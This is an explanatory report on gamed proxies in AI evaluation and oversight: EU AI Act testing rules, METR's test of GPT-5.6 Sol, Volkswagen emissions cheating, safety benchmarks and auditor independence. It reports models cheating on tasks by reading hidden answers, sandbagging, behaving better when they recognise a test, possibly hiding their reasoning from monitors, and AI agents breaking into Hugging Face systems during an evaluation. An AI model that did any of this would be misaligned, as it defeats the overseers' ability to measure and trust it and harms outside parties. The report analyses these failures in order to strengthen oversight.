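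Secrecy can fail suddenly. Bloomberg reported that a fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's secret rule and took $30,000 in one day. Updating the rule may not help. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) simulates a rule that its owner retrains every time people adapt to it. The rule's squared error on the latest data was always below 2, but once people responded to it, the error swung between about 4,200 and 1,490 in the first few rounds, because each new rule shifted weight to behaviour that people could game next.

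They chose the simulation's conditions to show how large the problem can be. When they used estimates from the Kenyan data instead, about four rounds of retraining produced a rule that performed nearly as well as the one they had designed to withstand gaming. Further retraining made the results worse, slightly for predicting income and more seriously for predicting intelligence. An evaluator who replaces questions only after developers have exploited them could get into a similar cycle.

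The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, who installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, including the number of calls and texts but not their content. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from offering loans, so they instead paid people according to what the app predicted about them, for example up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it predicted that they had a high income.

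In some weeks, participants received no reward for changing their behaviour, so the researchers could see how they normally used their phones. In other weeks, they could earn money for one specific action, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call. The researchers used these weeks to estimate how hard each behaviour was to change. Texts were easy to manipulate, calls were harder, and incoming messages were slightly harder than outgoing ones.

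The researchers assumed that the cost of changing a behaviour rises with the square of the change. A person whose normal level is *x*, and who gains β for each extra action, will then move to

*x* + β/*c*,

where *c* measures how costly the behaviour is to change. The standard rule for income deducted 0.395 shillings for every text a person sent and added 0.625 for every call. With their estimated costs of 0.035 and 0.48, an average participant would send about 11 fewer texts but make only 1.3 more calls.

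If everyone changed their behavior by the same amount, the researchers could subtract it. Gaming does damage because some people are better at it than others, and they start to look like people who really have high incomes. Participants near the top of the range found manipulation about twice as easy as those near the bottom. The researchers therefore chose weights for the new rule that would predict well after people had responded to it. For income, they cut the deduction for each sent text to 0.107 shillings, stopped counting incoming texts, and kept most of the weight on calls.

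In the final stage, the researchers randomly assigned people to the standard or the robust rule, and either kept the rule secret or disclosed it. An online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight's *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026), gives an example of a payment participants saw: 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent, minus 1 for every 10 evening texts sent or received, plus 5 for every 10 calls made. The app also had sliders that people could use to work out their earnings.

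The table shows the typical error in payments (the root mean squared error) across all the characteristics that the app tried to guess.

| Rule | Secret | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule increased its error by 23 per cent. The disclosed robust rule did 9.3 per cent worse than the secret standard rule, so better design removed more than half of the loss from disclosure. Both rules were still more accurate when kept secret.

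This evidence is stronger than evidence from a simulation because real people tried to game the rules for money. The advantage of the disclosed robust rule was statistically significant across all characteristics together, but not for income alone. Phone use was also a weak predictor to begin with, explaining only about 3 per cent of the variation in income or intelligence. Björkegren and colleagues suggest this is because they observed a small and fairly similar group of people for a short time. A lender with better data might lose more or less by publishing its rule.

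An AI evaluator could borrow the method by measuring how easily a developer can raise each part of a score without making the model more useful. For example, it could train a model to write longer answers, see how many extra votes they win, and reduce the credit for length to match. The estimates would need regular updates, because an AI company has far more money and time to find tricks than someone trying to earn $10 in a week. They would also miss any tricks the evaluator hadn't thought of. SWE-bench's users, for example, had not expected a model to read a bug's solution from the project's history.

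## Safety tests that count as legal evidence

Since August 2025, EU law has required developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to test them for serious risks. The goal is to prevent large-scale harm, but nobody can observe that harm before a model's release, so developers and regulators use test results as a proxy. A misleading test can therefore cause a regulator to leave a dangerous model on the market, which is a more serious mistake than a customer buying the wrong model because of a misleading leaderboard.

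### How a test result enters EU law

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires developers to evaluate models with "systemic risk" using protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". The Act defines this class of models partly by the amount of computation used to train them. The evaluations must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Developers must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against hacking.

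Article 55 doesn't name any tests or set a pass mark. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the European Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail, and developers can rely on it to show compliance until there is a harmonised European standard. Following such a standard creates a presumption of conformity, meaning that the law assumes the developer has met the duties the standard covers. The Code creates no such presumption, so signing it doesn't settle whether a particular test was good enough. A developer that uses neither the Code nor a standard has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

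The Code ties test results to the decision to release a model. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer divides each major risk into measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and explains how it will use them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. It then tests the model, allowing a safety margin in case the tests underestimate the danger. It may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable, and it must send its results and reasoning to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. The developer chooses the tiers and makes the first judgement about whether its own model is safe.

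The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). National authorities enforce most of the AI Act, but the Commission alone is responsible for general-purpose models, as JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* explains. The Act's *Article 92*, published online by the European Commission, lets the AI Office test a model when the developer's documents do not show whether the developer has complied. The office can also investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can then ask the developer to add safeguards, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

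The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) gives the Commission's testers better access than most outside evaluators have had. They can ask for the same access as the developer's employees, including access to the model's weights (the internal numbers that determine its behaviour). The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the developer cannot record the test questions. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market on initial evidence of a breach. These powers are only a few months old, so it is unclear how the Commission will handle a test result that a developer disputes.

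California relies more on publication than the EU does. Since January 2026, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about such risk. A test result in California is mainly evidence of whether a developer told the truth, while in the EU it also affects whether the developer may sell the model.

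### What the Code asks of a test

The Code requires tests to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that a result is accurate under the test's own conditions. Developers can improve it by, for example, running the test enough times and keeping its questions out of the training data. External validity means that the result is a good guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. Reproducibility means that other people can get the same result with the same data and methods. External validity is the hardest to achieve, because a test can give the same precise result every time and still poorly predict the model's behaviour in ordinary use.

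The Code also requires developers to make a serious effort at elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can do. A poor prompt, the wrong tools or too little computing time can lower a model's score, so developers must match the skill of the people who might misuse the model and test it with the tools that customers are likely to give it. They must also reduce the risk of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

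These rules are needed because developers, who want high scores on ordinary benchmarks, benefit from low scores on tests for dangerous capabilities. A low score makes a model easier to release, and a developer could get one by testing carelessly, without lying.

The Code gives developers one incentive to score low. A developer can skip outside evaluation of a risk if its new model is "similarly safe" to an older one that has passed a full assessment. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the older one on quick benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, and the developer must have no other reason to expect more risk. The second condition limits abuse, but quick benchmarks still seem a weak basis for skipping a more thorough test.

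For other models, qualified outside evaluators must also run tests, unless the developer looks for them and finds none. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 working days for most evaluations. Evaluators should have suitable access, which can include the model's written reasoning and a version with as few safeguards as possible.

The AI Office receives at least five random examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five examples can reveal a common problem but are usually too few to reveal a rare one. If a model cheats in 1 per cent of runs, there is about a 5 per cent chance that at least one of the five will show it. The office would need about 300 examples to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the cheating. It has the right to ask for more examples, and these odds are a good reason to do so routinely.

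### One model, three results

In June 2026 METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, obtained three very different results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from one set of tests. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the tests as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

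GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In some tasks, it obtained hidden information about the expected answer instead of solving the problem. METR's estimate depends heavily on how it counts those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
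| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

How testers score cheating can change their estimate of a model's time horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person a week. It solves three honestly, fails two and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule, 80 per cent if cheating counts as success, and 60 per cent if the tester excludes the five tasks on which it cheated. The tester would conclude that the model's time horizon is shorter than a week under METR's rule, but longer than a week under either of the others.

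Each rule rests on a different assumption about how the model would have done without cheating. Counting the attempts as failures assumes that it could have solved none of those tasks, and counting them as successes assumes that it could have solved them all. Leaving them out also skews the evidence, because it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. This is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

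METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. According to Transformer, the lowest would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The highest is far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure.

METR's usual scoring rule gives no credit for cheating and produces the lowest estimate of what GPT-5.6 Sol can do. That makes it the cautious choice if OpenAI wants to advertise the model's abilities, but the least cautious for a safety decision. If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would need them under two of the scoring rules but not under METR's usual one. A developer that chose its scoring rule after seeing the results could therefore decide whether its own promise applied.

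The Code requires developers to explain how they scored their evaluations, but that explanation doesn't show what the results would have been under other scoring rules. The AI Office could ask developers to choose their main scoring rule before testing and also report the results under the alternatives. This would take little extra work, since all three numbers come from the same runs.

METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of existing ones and could not fully automate AI research. This conclusion is plausible, but it rests mostly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, rather than on the test itself. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR reports that this requirement did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

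### Models that recognise tests

Testers can often spot cheating by reading a record of what a model did, but they have more difficulty telling whether the model detected a test and behaved better than it would in ordinary use.

Models can often distinguish tests from real conversations. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models a mixture of both and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one test and one real conversation, the best model would give the test the higher rating about 83 per cent of the time. People would do so 92 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

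Other researchers count how often a model raises the possibility of a test without being asked. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this in about 13 per cent of conversations in an automated safety test. The model may have recognised tests more often than that, because a model can react to signs of a test without mentioning them. Needham's figure depends on how artificial the chosen tests were. Newer models have overtaken those in both studies, so neither figure is a reliable current rate. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the test environment, but reported no rate.

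Evidence also suggests that models behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive AI, found in 2025 that models took fewer covert actions when their written reasoning treated a situation as a test. The size of this effect in ordinary use is unknown, because researchers can only measure it in tests.

A developer can choose the wrong model when models recognise that they are being tested. Suppose two versions never misbehave when they recognise a test, and never mistake ordinary use for one.

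| Version | Misbehaves in ordinary use | Recognises a test | Misbehaves in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% of the time | 20% of the time | 1.6% of the time |
| B | 4% of the time | 70% of the time | 1.2% of the time |

A developer that picks the version with the better test result will release B, which misbehaves twice as often in ordinary use. Repeating this choice with every new version may gradually select for models that are good at recognising tests, even if nobody intends it.

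METR has a similar concern. It was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI noticed and reported the misbehavior. If future models showed far fewer problems, METR could become more worried, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

### What happened when Europe changed its car tests

Car regulators faced this problem long before AI developers did. For decades, a new car in Europe had to pass a laboratory test, running on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds for about 20 minutes. Manufacturers knew the pattern and the temperature range in advance.

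In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in its diesel cars that detected official tests and turned on full pollution controls only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Researchers at West Virginia University helped uncover the problem by driving three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable emissions equipment. The two Volkswagens emitted 5 to 35 times the limit, but the third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within it, so the limit was achievable outside a laboratory.

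After the Volkswagen scandal, the UK government tested 37 popular diesel cars and found no evidence that other manufacturers had used similar illegal software. Yet cars built to the latest European standard emitted an average of about 500 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre on the road, compared with a laboratory limit of 80. Some manufacturers had designed their cars to reduce pollution controls at outdoor temperatures that are common in Europe but outside the range of the laboratory test.

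Since September 2017, new models have also had to pass a test on public roads. The first road limit for nitrogen oxides was 168 milligrams per kilometre, more than twice the laboratory limit, and the EU has since tightened it. ADAC, a German motoring club, found that early diesel models approved under the new rules emitted about three-quarters less of these gases than earlier cars built to the same basic standard. The road test probably caused much of the drop, though manufacturers also had reason to cut emissions after the scandal.

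For carbon dioxide, the EU instead replaced the old laboratory test with a more realistic one. In *From Laboratory to Road* (2018), the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, compared official figures with drivers' fuel records and found that the gap grew from about 8 per cent for new cars in 2001 to 39 per cent in 2017. Its later study of German cars under the new test found a gap of about 8 per cent for 2018 models and 14 per cent for 2022 models. The two studies' data are not identical, but they suggest that the new test removed most of the gap and that manufacturers then began to adapt to it.

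The gap was much larger for plug-in hybrids. New cars in the EU now record their own fuel consumption, and the European Commission reported in 2024 that plug-in hybrids' carbon dioxide emissions were about 3.5 times their official figures. Those figures were based on much more electric driving than owners actually did. More careful laboratory testing could not have revealed this, because the mistake was about how people would use the cars.

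The risks of AI models are harder to measure than car emissions. A regulator can measure exhaust in grams on any road, but the risk that people lose control of a model has no comparable unit, and nobody can let a catastrophe happen to measure it. Cars also pollute continuously, so a drive of about two hours provides plenty of data, whereas a model may behave dangerously only rarely. If it does so once in 100,000 conversations, testers need about 300,000 conversations for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it.

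Responsibility is also harder to establish than it was at Volkswagen, where engineers wrote the software on purpose and investigators could find it. A model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and there may be no identifiable piece of code for a regulator to ban.

### How far benchmark scores are from harm

Even if a model behaves the same in tests as in ordinary use, a benchmark may measure something far removed from the harm that regulators want to prevent. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) and found that 81 per cent tested only for risks that researchers already understood, usually with fixed prompts. Only two benchmarks looked for entirely unforeseen behaviour.

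Most of these benchmarks also ignore how serious a failure is. In 79 per cent of them, the main or only result is the share of answers that pass or fail, so a mild insult can count the same as useful advice on making a weapon. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and 14 of those justify the distinction with earlier research, industry standards or usage policies.

Yu and colleagues suggest adjusting a model's failure rate for how often people make each kind of request:

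estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests in that category

They illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 Anthropic model, using refusal rates from one benchmark and the share of requests from a large collection of real conversations. Their printed results for violence and sexual content do not match the formula, so the last column of this table is recalculated from their inputs.

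| Category | Refusal rate in the benchmark | Share of real requests | Harmful answers per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence or extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | about 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | about 9,000 |

The model refuses sexual requests slightly more often than violent ones, but the estimate for sexual content is about six times as high because people ask for it more often. A regulator who saw only the refusal rates would wrongly expect the estimate for violent content to be higher.

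However, this adjustment does not account for the severity of harms. One answer that encourages suicide can do more harm than thousands of explicit stories. The estimate is also reliable only if real requests are as hard to refuse as those in the benchmark, and it may be badly wrong if an attacker keeps trying new wording. It is more useful for common harms than for rare attacks, which are a main concern of the EU rules.

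Refusal rates are also easy to game. A developer could train a model to refuse anything that resembles a benchmark question, including harmless questions from a chemistry student, without making it much harder for an expert to misuse. Safety scores need to appear alongside the model's refusal rate on legitimate requests.

### Making the evidence more reliable

More realistic tests would help with both recognition and external validity. Developers can base tests on real conversations and give the model the same tools that customers use. The car data suggest that this can work well, but also that people adapt to a better test if its conditions stay fixed. AI testers would therefore have to keep changing the conditions and check how often models still recognise the tests. Some tests would still have to be artificial, because testers cannot give a model access to a real power grid to see whether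 it will attack the grid.

Monitoring after release avoids some of these problems because it observes ordinary use, which is what regulators care about. The Code requires developers to monitor their models and give outside evaluators free access to the most capable versions. Developers normally cannot delay publication of those evaluators' findings for more than 30 working days. They must also send the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

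Developers could check their earlier test results against monitoring data, as the EU does with fuel records from cars. If a test predicted one harmful answer per 10,000 requests and monitoring finds ten, the test was misleading. But a low count may just mean the developer did not look hard. Monitoring also comes too late to prevent irreversible harm, such as the release of a dangerous pathogen.

Combining several kinds of evidence works best when their errors differ, as with ensembles of reward models. Ten tests that a model recognises as tests may all give the same false reassurance. Records of how the model behaves during a developer's own daily work could help, as could its written reasoning. METR gave OpenAI credit for monitoring internal use extensively and for not training the model to make its reasoning look better. If a developer rewarded reasoning that appeared harmless, the model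 might learn to stop writing down its intentions, and testers would lose useful evidence.

Reporting the limits of a test is the easiest remedy. Only 34 per cent of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed specified the risks they left out. The Code goes further than most benchmark papers by requiring developers to list foreseeable conditions under which their case for safety would no longer hold. Developers must also update their reports when new developments seriously undermine the validity of their tests. Such statements could easily become standard wording that nobody reads, as many legal warnings have.

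They would matter more if uncertainty affected what a developer had to do. The Code's safety margin allows for this in principle, but the Code does not specify how large the margin should be. For a model like GPT-5.6 Sol, a regulator could expect the developer to choose safeguards based on the highest credible estimate until better tests rule it out. This would sometimes impose unnecessary safeguards, but it would also give developers a reason to pay for clearer tests.

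## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Outside auditors can check whether a company's safety tests and claims are sound, but an auditor who needs the company's business has a reason to be lenient. The strongest evidence on how to prevent this comes from a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the experiment, which changed how pollution auditors were chosen and paid.

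### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant in this study chose and paid a private audit firm, which visited three times a year to measure pollutants in air and water. The rules looked strict on paper, since a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, its teams had to renew their certification every two years, and the state's pollution regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports.

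Judging by their prices, many auditors seemed to be skipping the work. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, would have cost about 40,000.

The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to file these audits. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

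1. Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers picked at random.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of payment from the plant.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the colleges' readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

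The researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. At these plants, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, probably because a plant that passed narrowly attracted little attention. The new system reduced false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent.

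The plants also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to lose from an accurate report.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one. The improvement therefore did not depend on replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. This is a reason to doubt policies that rely mainly on choosing auditors with a good reputation.

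The researchers introduced all the parts together, so the experiment does not show how much each one contributed. The parts probably depended on each other. A higher fee would do little if a plant could secretly pay the auditor more, and repeat checks would be less effective if plants could still choose auditors known to be lenient. Random assignment would not help if the fee was too low to pay for the measurements. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that the accuracy bonus improved reporting further, but they did not test the bonus with a separate random group.

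The accuracy score was itself a proxy that auditors could have gamed. It averaged the differences between the auditor's readings and the colleges', so errors in opposite directions could cancel out. An auditor who reported water pollution half a standard deviation too high and air pollution half a standard deviation too low would have scored the same as one who got both right. There is no evidence that auditors did this, and averaging the sizes of the errors would have prevented it.

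The researchers caution that their results may not apply to other industries or countries. For AI, the main obstacle is repeating the auditor's checks. A second team can rerun an automated test of an AI model, just as it can remeasure sulphur dioxide at the same chimney, but a judgement about whether a company would notice a dangerous model in time is much harder to repeat.

### Credit rating agencies

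Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans and paid credit rating agencies to rate how safe the bundles were. A bank that did not get the top rating, AAA, could go to a more compliant agency. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, argues that the agencies followed their incentives, since being strict would have lost them customers immediately, while any penalty for an inaccurate rating was years away and too small to threaten the agency.

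The crisis alone does not prove that the payment system caused the bad ratings, since investors and regulators also misjudged the loans. Duflo and colleagues cite more specific evidence. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that one agency's surveillance team judged loan packages more accurately than its team with a business role.

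Leniency can be profitable for an auditor even when regulators punish it. Suppose an auditor expects to earn $1 million a year from a client for another five years, and a critical report would end the relationship. If a lenient report has a 10 per cent chance of leading to a $745,000 fine, the amount Scholl says accountants for the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid, the expected fine is $74,500. At those odds, the fine would have to be $50 million to offset the $5 million in fees the auditor would lose by writing a critical report.

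This leaves out the auditor's reputation, which can matter a lot. After Enron collapsed, clients abandoned its auditor, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. But Scholl points out that governments have since avoided putting other large accounting firms out of business, because so few are left.

In 2008, New York's attorney general made an agreement with rating agencies that required clients to pay up front. This makes it harder for a client that dislikes its rating to withhold the fee, but the client still decides which agency to hire next time.

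### What laws and the White House accord require

Under Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a large platform hires and pays its own auditor for its yearly audit, as is usual. The auditor's fee cannot depend on the result, and the auditor cannot examine the same platform for more than ten consecutive years or sell it related services in the year before or after the audit. These rules are sensible, but Gujarat's three-year limit was much stricter and did not prevent false reports.

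The platform must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises. It must also publish the report, but can remove confidential information. If the result is not fully positive, the platform has a month to explain what it will change or why it will not follow the auditor's recommendations. The European Commission can run its own investigation, as it has with TikTok, but the Act does not require anyone to repeat a random sample of each auditor's work.

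In the US, state legislators have taken up AI audits in measures including Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 813 and AB 1405. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let California's attorney general license private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. AB 1405, from the same year, proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency and that the public be able to report their misconduct. A register would make it easier to find and exclude bad auditors, but a developer could still choose the most lenient one on the list.

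President Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that this oversight is voluntary and that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see. A company that appoints a weak auditor could therefore say it has kept its promise.

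### Evaluators inside AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI also promised in September to accept "embedded evaluators", who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Before this, outside evaluators usually tested a nearly finished model shortly before its release. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that pre-release tests could not have caught this incident. The problem had begun well before outsiders normally see a model. Apollo Research does this kind of work and would benefit from more of it, but the argument is sound, because a test of the final model cannot reveal what earlier versions did inside the company.

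Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluations, but *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic also said pooled or government funding would be better.

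An auditor's other business with the company it audits is probably a larger conflict of interest than the audit fee. Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide, so a critical report could endanger that business as well as the evaluation contract. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

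METR's arrangement with Anthropic is more independent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was redacted.

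Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is developing three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest do narrow investigations and need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in that tier while it reviews part of Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic may give it more access afterwards. This could be a reasonable way to build trust with a new partner, but the prospect of more access also gives the evaluator a reason to write a mild first report.

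According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank examiner works for a regulator with legal powers, and a bank that dislikes the results cannot end the inspection. Anthropic invited METR and can presumably choose not to invite it again.

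AI companies and evaluators also negotiated the terms of publication. As recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports, according to people who spoke to Reuters for The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text. The sources were anonymous, but there is a precedent for such control, since OpenAI had to approve METR's June report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication.

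### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced a more limited programme on 16 November. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying the programme supports its commitments under the White House accord. The four assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from reward signals. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than what METR had proposed.
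- Apollo Research will spend four months assessing whether models try to undermine their developers' controls and whether OpenAI would detect it.
- Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, will spend six weeks reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to find deception, manipulation and the gaming of reward signals.
- Goodfire, which analyses what happens inside AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

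Transluce is unusually open about the pilot's terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides on any request for more access. It can also ask for redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

The ban on publishing results about internal models removes much of the public benefit of working inside the company. If Transluce finds a serious problem in an unreleased model and nothing similar in a released one, the public report will include only the result for the released model. But the full findings go to the OpenAI Foundation board committee that oversees safety, so somebody with authority over the company will read them.

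Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI and the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If employees who are not on an approved list contact the assessors, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, adds that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

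The approved list probably does more harm than the lack of Slack. An employee who knows about a problem may be unwilling to describe it if the company will learn about the conversation. Zvi explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research also cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the assessors establish it independently. But Apollo can say when OpenAI refused to confirm something.

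Zvi, a writer on AI policy, thinks the assessors are well chosen and the projects valuable, but says the programme does not fulfil Altman's promise. He notes that none of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher and argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over so much of its content. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the restrictions the article criticises also appear in the assessors' own announcements. OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

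This table compares the audits that the Digital Services Act requires with three of the voluntary arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act audit | The platform | The platform | Relevant data and premises | Public, without confidential information |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Details unsettled when announced | Details unsettled when announced |
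| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR, which says it takes no money from leading AI companies | Similar to Anthropic's risk teams | METR decides, subject to narrow redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI | Transluce, with computing costs covered by OpenAI | Selected models, tests and documents | Released models only, subject to redactions |

In all four, the company being evaluated chooses the evaluator. None has Gujarat's random assignment or repeat checks, and a lenient evaluator risks little apart from its reputation. METR and Transluce avoid direct payment, which removes one of the pressures on the Gujarat auditors. But both still need the company's permission for access, and an organisation whose influence depends on access may be reluctant to lose it.

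### What "Frontier AI Auditing" proposes

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for a permanent system. Auditors would use secure access to confidential information to verify a developer's claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. The audit would examine the whole organisation, including models used only internally, protection against theft, and how managers make safety decisions. It would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, poor information security, and social effects such as addiction to chatbots.

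Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. They recommend level 1, which matches current best practice, as a starting point for all leading developers, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Level 2 requires access to more confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the organisation. At level 4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, and they propose research and trials to develop them.

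These levels would help readers compare an audit based on a few supplied documents with one based on months of independent work. They could also mislead readers, because a company might advertise its level as a safety grade when it measures the strength of the evidence. For example, a level 2 audit could provide good evidence that a company's safeguards are poor.

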